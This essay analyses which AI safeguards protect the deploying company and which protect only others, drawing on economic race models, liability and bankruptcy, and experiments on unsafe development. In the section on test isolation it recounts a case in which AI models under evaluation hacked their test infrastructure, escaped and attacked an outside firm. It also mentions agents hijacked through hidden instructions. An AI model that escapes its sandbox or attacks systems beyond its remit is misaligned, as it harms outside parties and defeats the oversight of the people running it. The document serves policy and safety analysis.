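# Which AI safeguards protect their own operator and which protect only others

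## Sorting safeguards by who pays when they are removed

An AI safeguard is any device, rule or practice that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe, but requires the organisation using it to give up some money, time or performance. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen, access rules for a lab's servers, a few weeks of testing before release, and a written promise to stop training if a model proves too dangerous. Because safeguards require these sacrifices, competition gives AI companies a reason to cut back on them.

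Safeguards differ in who is harmed when they are removed. If a lab leaves its servers open and a thief copies its best model, the lab has lost its main product. If the same lab switches off a filter that blocks fake nude pictures, the people in the pictures suffer, and the lab may never hear from them. A company under pressure would therefore probably keep its server security longer than its filters. Evidence on whether companies actually do this would help determine which safeguards need to be required by law.

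The deployer, or operator, is the organisation that runs the system and decides whether a safeguard stays. A rival is an organisation or state that competes with the deployer, for example for a market or a military lead. A third party is anyone harmed who is neither the deployer nor a rival. Customers count as third parties under this definition, but unlike bystanders, they can take their money elsewhere.

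To classify a safeguard, we can imagine removing it, list the accidents and misuses that would become more likely, and identify who would bear the loss from each. The safeguard is self-protecting if the deployer's own share of the loss is large, and other-protecting if most of the loss falls on rivals or third parties.

An externality is a cost that someone's choice imposes on others without the chooser being charged for it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, illustrate this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Buyers who know that a car is unsafe will refuse it or pay less, so the manufacturer loses revenue if its cars endanger the people inside. Pedestrians can't put the same pressure on the manufacturer because they aren't the ones buying the car. Askell and colleagues expect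 companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people in the pedestrian's position. They see the same problem in face recognition, where a company may find that safeguards against abuse cost more than they return unless the law makes it liable.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe this as a market failure and add that companies have even less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists misinformation, cheaper cyberattacks and catastrophic risk among the harms whose costs AI firms do not fully bear. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe how a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures while everyone benefits, including competitors who paid nothing. Each company therefore has a reason to wait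 for the others to pay.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insured people always have some reason to avoid accidents to themselves, because these cause losses that money cannot make good. An insured firm that harms strangers does not automatically have this reason to take care.

### The condition for keeping a safeguard

A deployer that looks only to its own interest keeps a safeguard when:

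own share × added accident probability × total loss > running cost saved + advantage gained over rivals

The left side is the deployer's expected loss from removing the safeguard. The added accident probability is how much removal raises the chance of an accident, and the total loss is the combined loss to everyone if that accident happens. All of these are the deployer's own estimates, so a deployer that fails to see a danger will remove even a safeguard that protects only the deployer.

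On the right side, the running cost includes data collection, testing, research and lost performance. Askell and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that makes a self-driving car safer but slower. The advantage over rivals is harder to estimate. A company that reaches the market early can lock in customers, keep its inventions secret or patented, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues concede that these advantages may often be larger. If so, a safeguard that delays a release hurts the company less than a worried manager thinks.

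To illustrate the condition, suppose that removing a safeguard raises the chance of an accident over a year by 2 percentage points, and that the accident would cost $500 million in total. Removal then adds $10 million in expected losses. Suppose it also brings the deployer $4 million in savings and new business.

| Own share | Deployer's expected loss | Gain from removal: $4 million | Gain from removal: $12 million |
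|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $9 million | keeps the safeguard | drops it |
| 10% | $1 million | drops it | drops it |

Suppose removing a safeguard gains a deployer $4 million but creates an expected loss of $10 million. The deployer benefits from keeping the safeguard only if it would bear more than 40% of that loss. A deployer that bears 10% would drop the safeguard, even though the total loss far exceeds the gain, because $9 million of the loss falls on others. If the gain rises to $12 million, for example because a rival has caught up, even a deployer that bears the entire loss would drop the safeguard.

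That trade can benefit the deployer while leaving people as a whole worse off. Suppose $2 million of the $12 million is saved running cost and the other $10 million is business won from rivals. That business only moves from one company to another, so people as a whole take on $10 million of expected harm to save $2 million. If every competitor then removes the safeguard too, none of them wins any business. Each saves $2 million but takes on $9 million of expected loss, its 90% share of the harm. They would all have done better to keep the safeguard, but any company that kept it alone would have lost customers. Askell and colleagues describe this kind of situation when they call responsible AI development a collective action problem. As this example shows, the problem can affect even safeguards that also protect the deployer.

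So the own share should make the most difference under moderate pressure. It should make little difference where removal gains almost nothing, since deployers then keep nearly every safeguard, or where removal gains more than the whole expected loss. The size of the loss also matters. Five per cent of a $10 billion disaster is $500 million, as much as the entire loss in the example, so a deployer might guard against such a disaster with some care even though nearly all of the loss would fall on others. Bankruptcy limits this effect, because a firm can't lose more than it owns.

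*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models AI agents and cyber risk, and its model contains the same quantity in another form. A breach has probability p and costs the firm L, while its expected cost to society is (1 + e) × p × L, where e is the damage to outsiders per dollar of damage to the firm. The firm's own share is therefore 1/(1 + e). At a 10% share, outsiders lose nine dollars for every dollar the firm loses, and at a 90% share they lose about eleven cents.

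### Ten AI safeguards

The table applies the test to safeguards that AI companies use or have promised. The sorting is a judgement about who would bear most of the loss under current law.

| Safeguard | Who mainly bears the loss from removal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Deployer | Whoever copies the weights has the model, and the deployer's lead goes with it. Third parties lose too if the thief strips out the filters. |
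| Isolation of test systems from other networks | Deployer and third parties | A model that breaks out can damage the deployer's own systems and anything that they connect to. |
| Defences against hijacked agents | Deployer, then its customers and partners | An attacker who hides instructions in an email or web page can turn an agent on the files and accounts of the firm that runs it. |
| Permission prompts before an agent acts | Whoever runs the agent | An agent that never asks can delete its own user's files or spend its own user's money. |
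| Filters on biological and cyber misuse | Third parties | The victims of an attack usually have no dealings with the deployer. |
| Filters on sexual images of real people | Third parties | The person in the picture bears the harm, while the deployer may gain a user. |
| Protections for minors | Third parties | The child and the family bear the harm. It reaches the deployer only through lawsuits, regulators and the press. |
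| Pre-release tests | Depends on the test | Tests for ordinary faults protect the deployer's sales. Tests for dangerous abilities mostly protect strangers. |
| Pledges to pause development | Everyone, rivals included | The deployer would be one victim among very many, and it pays the full price of stopping. |
| Incident disclosure | Third parties and rivals | Others cannot defend themselves against a failure they have not heard of. Silence often spares the deployer embarrassment. |

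Few of these rows fit neatly into one category. Isolating test systems looked like a lab's internal matter until July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped the test and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more, and almost all of that extra damage would have fallen on others. The case also shows why disclosure protects others, since Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

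In the row on permission prompts, the answer depends on who the deployer is. A programmer who switches off a coding agent's prompts on a work laptop risks that laptop, while a lab that ships the agent with the prompts off risks its customers' laptops. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this division in an AI supply chain where one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In its example, travel agencies' chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, but in the main version of the model the provider's does not suffer directly. The provider gains from safer models only through the fees that agencies will pay for them, and since those fees do not capture the full benefit, it may invest too little in safety. The model leaves out catastrophic risks. For ordinary errors, though,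 it gives a reason to ask which company in the chain can remove each safeguard, because the same filter may protect its operator when an agency controls it but only others when the provider does.

### What a cost to rivals means

A deployer may be indifferent if removing a safeguard harms strangers, but it can profit if the removal harms rivals, because a competitor that falls behind leaves more for the deployer to win. Harm to rivals can therefore weaken a deployer's reason to keep a safeguard more than harm to bystanders does, unless some of that harm also reaches the deployer.

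The most obvious way removing a safeguard can harm its operator is through a catastrophe that both sides share, such as a runaway AI system that kills its developers along with everyone else. Askell and colleagues count a high shared loss among the things that help competitors cooperate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, finds that the shared loss does not deter the leader in a race with a follower. The leader compares deploying now with letting the follower deploy. If the system turns out unsafe, the leader suffers the catastrophe either way, so only the prize differs between the two options.

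The two positions differ in whether the deployer believes its own restraint changes anything. In the condition above, the leader would lose enormously in a shared catastrophe, but removing the safeguard adds close to zero to the probability of an accident if a rival would run the same risk next month. A lab that believes it is well ahead, or that others would follow its example, should estimate a higher added probability and keep the safeguard.

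Rivals can also suffer through the rules that follow an accident. OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. Three days later, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a bipartisan bill that would require all the top AI firms to build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) also tied the breach to a House bill, introduced in September, that would set new security standards for companies. The proposed rules covered OpenAI's competitors as well. If five equal firms share the cost of such rules, the firm that caused them pays only a fifth, so each firm can damage the industry's reputation while bearing only part of the cost. A large firm might even benefit if the paperwork is a greater burden on its smaller competitors.

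Between states, the harm to a rival can be an accidental attack. Askell and colleagues list the unintended escalation of a conflict involving autonomous weapons among the longer-term dangers of careless development. When a weapon fires on an adversary by mistake, the adversary suffers first, and how much the deployer suffers depends on how the adversary responds. A device that prevents accidental firing therefore protects the side that carries the weapon if the enemy can retaliate in kind, but it may protect only the people the weapon would hit if the enemy is weak.

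### Mixed protection, divided deployers and shifting costs

One safeguard often blocks several kinds of accident, so the lab's losses and other people's losses have to be added up separately. Suppose, again with invented figures, that weaker protection of model weights adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a theft that costs the lab $200 million in lost business, and 1 point to the chance that a thief uses the model in an attack that costs strangers $1 billion. The lab's expected loss is $4 million and the strangers' is $10 million, so the lab's share is about 29%. By share alone, this is an other-protecting safeguard. But the lab will keep it as long as removing it gains less than $4 million, and the strangers get their $10 million of protection free. They get no more protection than the lab needs for itself, and they lose it if the lab no longer has its own reason to secure the weights,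 for example because it decides to publish them.

"The deployer" is also a simplification. Owners lose when the share price falls, managers when they miss a launch date or lose their jobs, and workers when an accident injures them or their employer builds something they are ashamed of. A manager whose bonus depends on shipping this quarter may drop a safeguard that the owners would gladly have paid for. The own share that counts is then the manager's, which can be tiny even when the company's is large. People inside a firm can also push to keep a safeguard. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers only as a worst case, and they observe that technology workers have shown concern for the social effects of what they build. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only for profit can help to make it true, and this warning applies to the condition above. Some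 safeguards that protect only others may survive because the people in charge do not want to hurt anyone, and the own share cannot be used to predict which ones.

The deployer's own share of the harm can also change while the safeguard and the accident stay the same. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the term "priced liability wedge" for the degree to which the risk from unchecked AI agents reaches the deployer's bottom line, and says that insurance requirements, law enforcement, disclosure duties and damage to reputation widen it. Publicity alone can widen it somewhat. After the Hugging Face breach, senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information, as ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Answering senators takes executives' time and keeps the story in the news, so the deployer bears some of the consequences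 of a breach at another company.

Liability can shift far more of the cost to the deployer, provided someone can show whose system did the damage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that places a mistaken order, which affects a vendor's books, a rival's revenue and perhaps the safety of workers who never agreed to the agent's use. A court can make the deployer pay for those losses only if a record links the agent's decision to the result. This makes logs of agents' actions an unusual safeguard. They may prevent few accidents themselves, but they increase the deployer's share of the losses from accidents that still happen, so deployers have a selfish reason to log little. Bengio and colleagues consider it unsettled whether existing liability law is adequate for AI systems, because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders,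 deployers and users.

A rule can also change a developer's incentives without changing the developer's own share of the harm. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a developer posts capital before it deploys and forfeits it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not an accident follows. Unlike the shared ruin, this penalty does not cancel out, and a larger one raises the value that the prize must reach before the leader deploys. A duty that binds every competitor reduces the advantage of dropping a safeguard, which may be partly why companies sometimes ask for one. Seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company wanted compulsory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford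 (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, by early December three federal bills would have given the government power to block dangerous models, and a White House task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If all the developers comply, each one's rivals will also be paying for auditors.

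## What models of competition predict

In the condition for keeping a safeguard, the advantage over rivals is a fixed number. In a race, that advantage depends on what the rivals do, and they are making the same calculation. Economists and political scientists model this with game theory, looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own choice. In several of these models, a disaster ruins whoever causes it, so researchers can use them to test whether fear of one's own ruin is enough to keep a safeguard in place.

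### Two teams racing to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

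A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, teams tend to differ widely in capability, and cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

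Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s whoever builds it, and the team values its own success e more than a rival's. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

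s × e / µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

If µ is larger than e × n, the teams choose complete safety.

For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If both teams started with complete safety, each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win 59.5% of the time with an AI that avoids disaster 90% of the time, for an expected payoff of about 0.54. The team therefore expects to gain from the cut, even though a disaster would destroy everything it hoped to win. Its rival then has the same reason to cut. When both reach 0.5, each expects a payoff of only 0.25, half of what it expected when both were completely safe.

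Halving the enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 brings both teams back to complete safety, while increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk of disaster to 80%. When e = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster, so the prospect of its own ruin can't deter it if it expects to lose.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns only its own capability, because a weak team compensates by taking risks. It is also 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because the stronger team can be only as careful as its lead allows, which is not very careful in a close race.

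### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Teams in this model cut safety both because they want to win and because others bear some of the damage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) separates the two causes. It models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to accumulate. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If there is none, one lab wins a commercial prize. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three arrive together.

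Since the three labs are equal, each owns a third of what a catastrophe would destroy, so it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality. One third overstates a lab's own share of the loss, because the model leaves out everything the public would lose.

Gan then asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a lab to accept it. If a common rule bound all three labs to the same pace, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25% in cumulative hazard, which for small risks is close to 0.25 percentage points of probability. A lab choosing alone would require three times as much, 0.75%, because of the hazard externality. If the prize also depended on arriving early, the lab would require 8.3%.

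At that threshold the labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance. The table shows the results when Gan removes only one of the two causes, both in this case and in one where racing at full speed carries a 25% risk. The two approximate figures are calculated from Gan's percentages.

| What pushes the labs to go faster | Chance of catastrophe, high-risk case | Chance of catastrophe, lower-risk case |
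|---|---|---|
| The prize and the hazard externality | 75% | 25% |
| The hazard externality alone | 12% | about 10% |
| The prize alone, with each lab counting all the hazard it adds | 33% | about 8% |
| Neither, as under a common rule | 6% | 4% |

In the high-risk case, removing the contest for the prize first closes 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, or over 90% of the gap. If the labs already count all the hazard they add, removing the contest closes only 39%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to every benefit of speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. In the lower-risk case, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and the average over both orders is 44%. Making each lab bear the full hazard reduces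 the risk slightly more in that case than abolishing the contest does.

These figures depend heavily on inputs that Gan chose. The 18 months, the three labs and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 25% comes from a different group's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, that the prize makes up half of what the labs stand to gain, and that computing power doubles every six months. Gan then sets the model's sensitivity to a head start so that labs choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The 18-month race is therefore an assumption, and the model calculates how strong the contest must be to explain it and how long the labs would take without that contest.

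If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the prize doesn't explain most of the danger, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, but these are general estimates, and the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher. Someone who accepts the survey figures as the full-speed risk has little reason to attribute most of the danger to the prize.

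Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All the labs would work from the same knowledge and arrive together, so none could get ahead by working harder. Publication would also remove the hazard externality. A lab that keeps its findings private gets all the time its research saves but bears only a third of the added hazard. If every lab published, its effort would move the shared arrival date only a third as far, so it would get a third of the benefit and bear a third of the hazard. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real releases come late, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

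Labs that do extra safety work, by contrast, still have a reason to hurry. When every lab in Gan's model must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the risk falls to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

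### When falling behind makes a competitor reckless

Gan's labs are equally matched, but the two states in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) may start unequal. In each period, a state can deploy a new military technology or wait until it understands the technology better. If it deploys, it can choose a powerful version, which makes both victory and disaster more likely, or a weaker version that it understands well. A disaster is worse for each state than losing.

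The state that is behind waits if it can tolerate its rival winning or if its own technology is too poor to win. It gambles if it dreads losing and its inferior technology still has a decent chance. If it catches up, the danger falls, because more knowledge lets it get the same performance at lower risk. A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a close race between teams that know each other's capabilities is the most dangerous kind. The results differ because a state in the newer model can wait for safer technology, and one that has caught up has a good chance of winning with it.

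An extension of the model is more relevant to self-protecting safeguards. In it, Stafford and colleagues make the disaster harm only the state that deployed the technology, and they find the same pattern. A state no longer needs to win quickly to prevent its rival from causing a shared disaster, but there is still a reward for deploying first. Both states can end up taking risks that leave them worse off than if they had agreed to be careful. As a historical example, they cite the United States' rapid switch from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed over 15,000 people. *To regulate or not* (2019) likewise models developers who move faster and save money by skipping safety steps, and only those developers can suffer the resulting setback.

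In the model by Stafford and colleagues, safer technology can make disaster more likely. In one numerical example, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have if it carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster each time. Above about 20%, they hold back. An improvement that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead them to deploy the dangerous version and raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. This happens mainly when enmity is low, because bitter enemies would deploy that version anyway.

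Their work also complicates Gan's case for publication. A laggard with no hope of winning stays out of the race, but shared secrets could make it just capable enough to gamble on winning.

### Protection that is worth less when others are careless

A company may have a large stake in its own safety and still get little from protecting itself. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) shows this with airlines that transfer luggage to one another. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may also arrive in a bag transferred from another airline. In 1988, a bomb that another airline had accepted destroyed Pan Am flight 103, and the consequences put Pan Am out of business.

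In one example with two airlines, an airline that doesn't screen bags has a 10% chance of accepting a bomb and a 20% chance of passing one to its partner. An explosion costs the victim 1,000, and screening costs 95. If the partner screens its bags, an airline that also screens avoids an expected loss of 100, so it pays the 95. If the partner doesn't screen, a bomb from the partner has a 20% chance of destroying the airline's plane anyway. If that happens, screening its own bags has no value, because the airline can only be ruined once. The expected benefit of screening therefore falls from 100 to 80, which is less than it costs.

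There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does. Each airline pays 95 in the first and expects to lose 280 in the second. An airline in the second would start screening if it were sure that the other would too. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to unequal companies and works out when a change by some of them leads the rest to follow.

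Computer networks are worse, because one infected machine can infect all the others. If we keep the same probabilities and losses but connect ten computers, nine of them unprotected, the value of protecting the tenth falls from 100 to about 13. That value approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. A company that connects its AI agents to the systems of careless partners would have a similar problem, because it can secure its own agents and still lose its data through a partner's systems.

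By contrast, a visible burglar alarm sends burglars to the neighbours' houses, as Kunreuther and Heal point out. If a burglar picks one of five houses at random, each has a 20% chance of being the target. Once one house installs a perfect alarm, the chance for each of the other four rises to 25%. Protecting model weights is probably similar when a thief would accept any leading model. Each lab that improves its security makes the others more attractive targets, which gives them a stronger reason to improve theirs. So when rivals become careless, a lab's incentive to invest can rise for one safeguard and fall for another, even if both protect the lab itself.

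### Losses that stop at bankruptcy

In 1986, the economist Steven Shavell described how bankruptcy can weaken a firm's incentive to be safe, which he called the judgment-proof problem. If an accident could cost more than a firm's assets, the firm has too little reason to prevent it, even where the law makes it liable for all the harm.

Suppose dropping a safeguard is worth $30 million a year to a firm, including business won from rivals, and raises the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. Suppose also that a court would make the firm pay for all the harm until its money ran out.

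| Harm from the accident | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss of a firm worth $2 billion | Expected loss of a firm worth $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $20 million | $200 million |

Liability works worst for the largest disasters. If the possible accident would cause $10 billion in harm, the larger firm keeps the safeguard and the smaller one drops it. If it would cause $100 billion, the smaller firm's expected loss is still $20 million, so the share of the expected harm that it bears falls from 20% to 2%.

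Competition can also change whether a firm has enough at stake to keep a safeguard. If the larger firm falls behind and its value drops to $2 billion, it has less to lose and will abandon a safeguard that it used to keep. Companies can therefore face a version of the laggard's gamble without any enmity between them. Gan's model has the same limit, since each lab loses only its own business and its chance at the prize in a catastrophe.

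### Would developers race if they would die too?

Bankruptcy limits a firm's losses, but its managers and engineers could also lose their lives. Some people therefore doubt that anyone would race towards a technology that might kill its makers. If a developer died along with eight billion other people, that death would be a tiny share of the total loss, but the developer would still have lost everything.

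*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, expresses the objection as a simple model. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In the post's model, two sides can each build superintelligent AI or pause. If both pause, nothing changes. The first side to build it either wins, or it loses control of the AI, which is a catastrophe for both sides.

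Suppose winning is worth 1, losing to the other side's AI is worth −1, a catastrophe is worth −9, and both sides pausing is worth 0. If the builder has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, building while the other side pauses has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so a selfish side would rather pause too. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but above that threshold both sides will pause if each trusts the other to. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1%.

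Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two firms that care only about profit. Each firm can speed up, slow down or pause development while safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back together, and when it is high, holding back together is the equilibrium. The prospect of their own ruin can therefore restrain firms from racing if they recognise how dangerous it is.

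The objection is weakest at that proviso, because people act on the risk they believe in, and a developer may be too optimistic about its own system. With the payoffs above, a side that puts the risk at 5% when it is really 20% would build even if its rival paused. More competitors make such a mistake more likely. If ten labs judge the risk independently and each has a 10% chance of badly underestimating it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will go ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this problem, in which the least cautious actor decides for everyone, the "unilateralist's curse". It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

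A developer who understands the danger may still accept some of it to win the competition. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models competitors who each choose how many restrictions to put on their technology. Fewer restrictions make a technology more powerful, and the least restricted one determines the risk of a catastrophe that hits everyone. In this model, if a small advantage in power is decisive enough, every competitor removes all its restrictions, even when the prize for winning is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

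Suppose that two competitors value the prize at a hundredth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and that a system 1% more powerful than its rival wins 73% of the time. Starting from even odds, a competitor that becomes 1% more powerful raises its chance of winning by 23 percentage points, which is worth 0.23% of the catastrophic loss. It will therefore accept up to about 0.23 percentage points of extra catastrophe risk. Its rival then does the same, which restores even odds, leaves both in more danger, and gives each the same incentive to take another small step.

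Polborn's historical example is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote in his memoir that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. He decided to stop the project only if the calculated chance was above about three in a million. It was slightly lower, so the project continued. Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. Compton accepted a risk that nobody could measure, even though he would have died with everyone else.

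The prize in an AI race could also be personal. In the discussion under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a commenter argues that a decision-maker who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might think a fast race would let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying. The post's author replies that government officials probably don't reason this way but that the heads of AI labs might. For someone who values winning as much as they fear catastrophe, the threshold in the post's model rises from 10% to 50%.

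The number of competitors also affects how strongly the prize encourages risk-taking, but the models differ on whether more competitors increase or reduce this effect. Polborn finds the most recklessness with two competitors, because in a larger field a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner. In Gan's high-risk case, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and here too a more fragmented industry puts more into speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to be worse off for it.

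Companies may do this because they believe a rival will build the technology anyway. In the blog post's model, if the other side is certain to build, pausing gives a payoff of −2.6 and building gives −1.8. The chance of catastrophe is 20% either way, so a side that pauses gives up its chance of winning without making catastrophe less likely. The same reasoning leads to the result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where the leader expects the follower to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh's firms behave differently because each can see the other pause and knows the other also wants to survive.

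In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and examines what happens when a firm suspects that its rival would never stop. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster strikes, even if both are rational and would rather stop. At intermediate levels of trust, they could either stop at once or race to disaster, and better monitoring can make things worse because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

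A developer that races because it believes a rival will build anyway can therefore cause the rival to build. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a state's own interest, partly because it makes the state's opponent more likely to race. Restraint can also help even when rivals carry on. In Gan's high-risk case, if one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow down a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The blog post's model rules this out by assuming that a second builder adds no danger. If every racing lab adds some danger of its own, a developer who wants to live has a reason to hold back alone, though it gives up much of its chance at the prize.

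### How far a deployer's own losses protect a safeguard

In most of these models, competitors are more careful when they bear a larger share of the harm themselves, but a large enough prize outweighs this effect. In Gan's high-risk case, raising the share each lab bears of the hazard it adds from one third to the whole cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33%. That is far above the 6% under the common rule, because the labs are still competing for the prize. In Polborn's model, the prize doesn't have to be large to outweigh the effect, as long as a small advantage decides who wins.

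This suggests that whether a lab keeps a safeguard under competition may depend as much on how long it delays a release as on whom it protects. A lab can restrict access to its model weights without much delay, so competition gives it little reason to stop. Months of testing for a fault that could ruin the lab also protect the lab, but they reduce its lead. The models predict that labs will cut the tests first. However, the models assume that competitors weigh risks and prizes consistently. Researchers have begun to check this by having people play such races, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

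## Experiments on risk to oneself and harm to others

If competitors weigh risks and prizes consistently, a greater threat to themselves should make them more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han tested this by paying people to compete in an online race. Each player represented a company competing against one other for "technological supremacy".

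In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earned 2 points and Safe earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each.

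A setback could then wipe out everything the winner had earned in the game. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% cap, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the probability of the loss. The winner's own share of it was always 100%, because a setback never harmed the other player.

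The table shows a player's expected earnings, in points, if both players made the same choice in every round. The figures follow from the researchers' formulas.

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 6.8 |

Under the two higher caps, the better choice depends on what the rival does. If these were the only strategies, a player under the 60% cap would earn more from Safe only if the rival was at least 68% likely to play Safe too. Under the 90% cap, a 3% chance of the rival playing Safe would be enough. Raising the cap from 60% to 90% should therefore have made Safe much more common.

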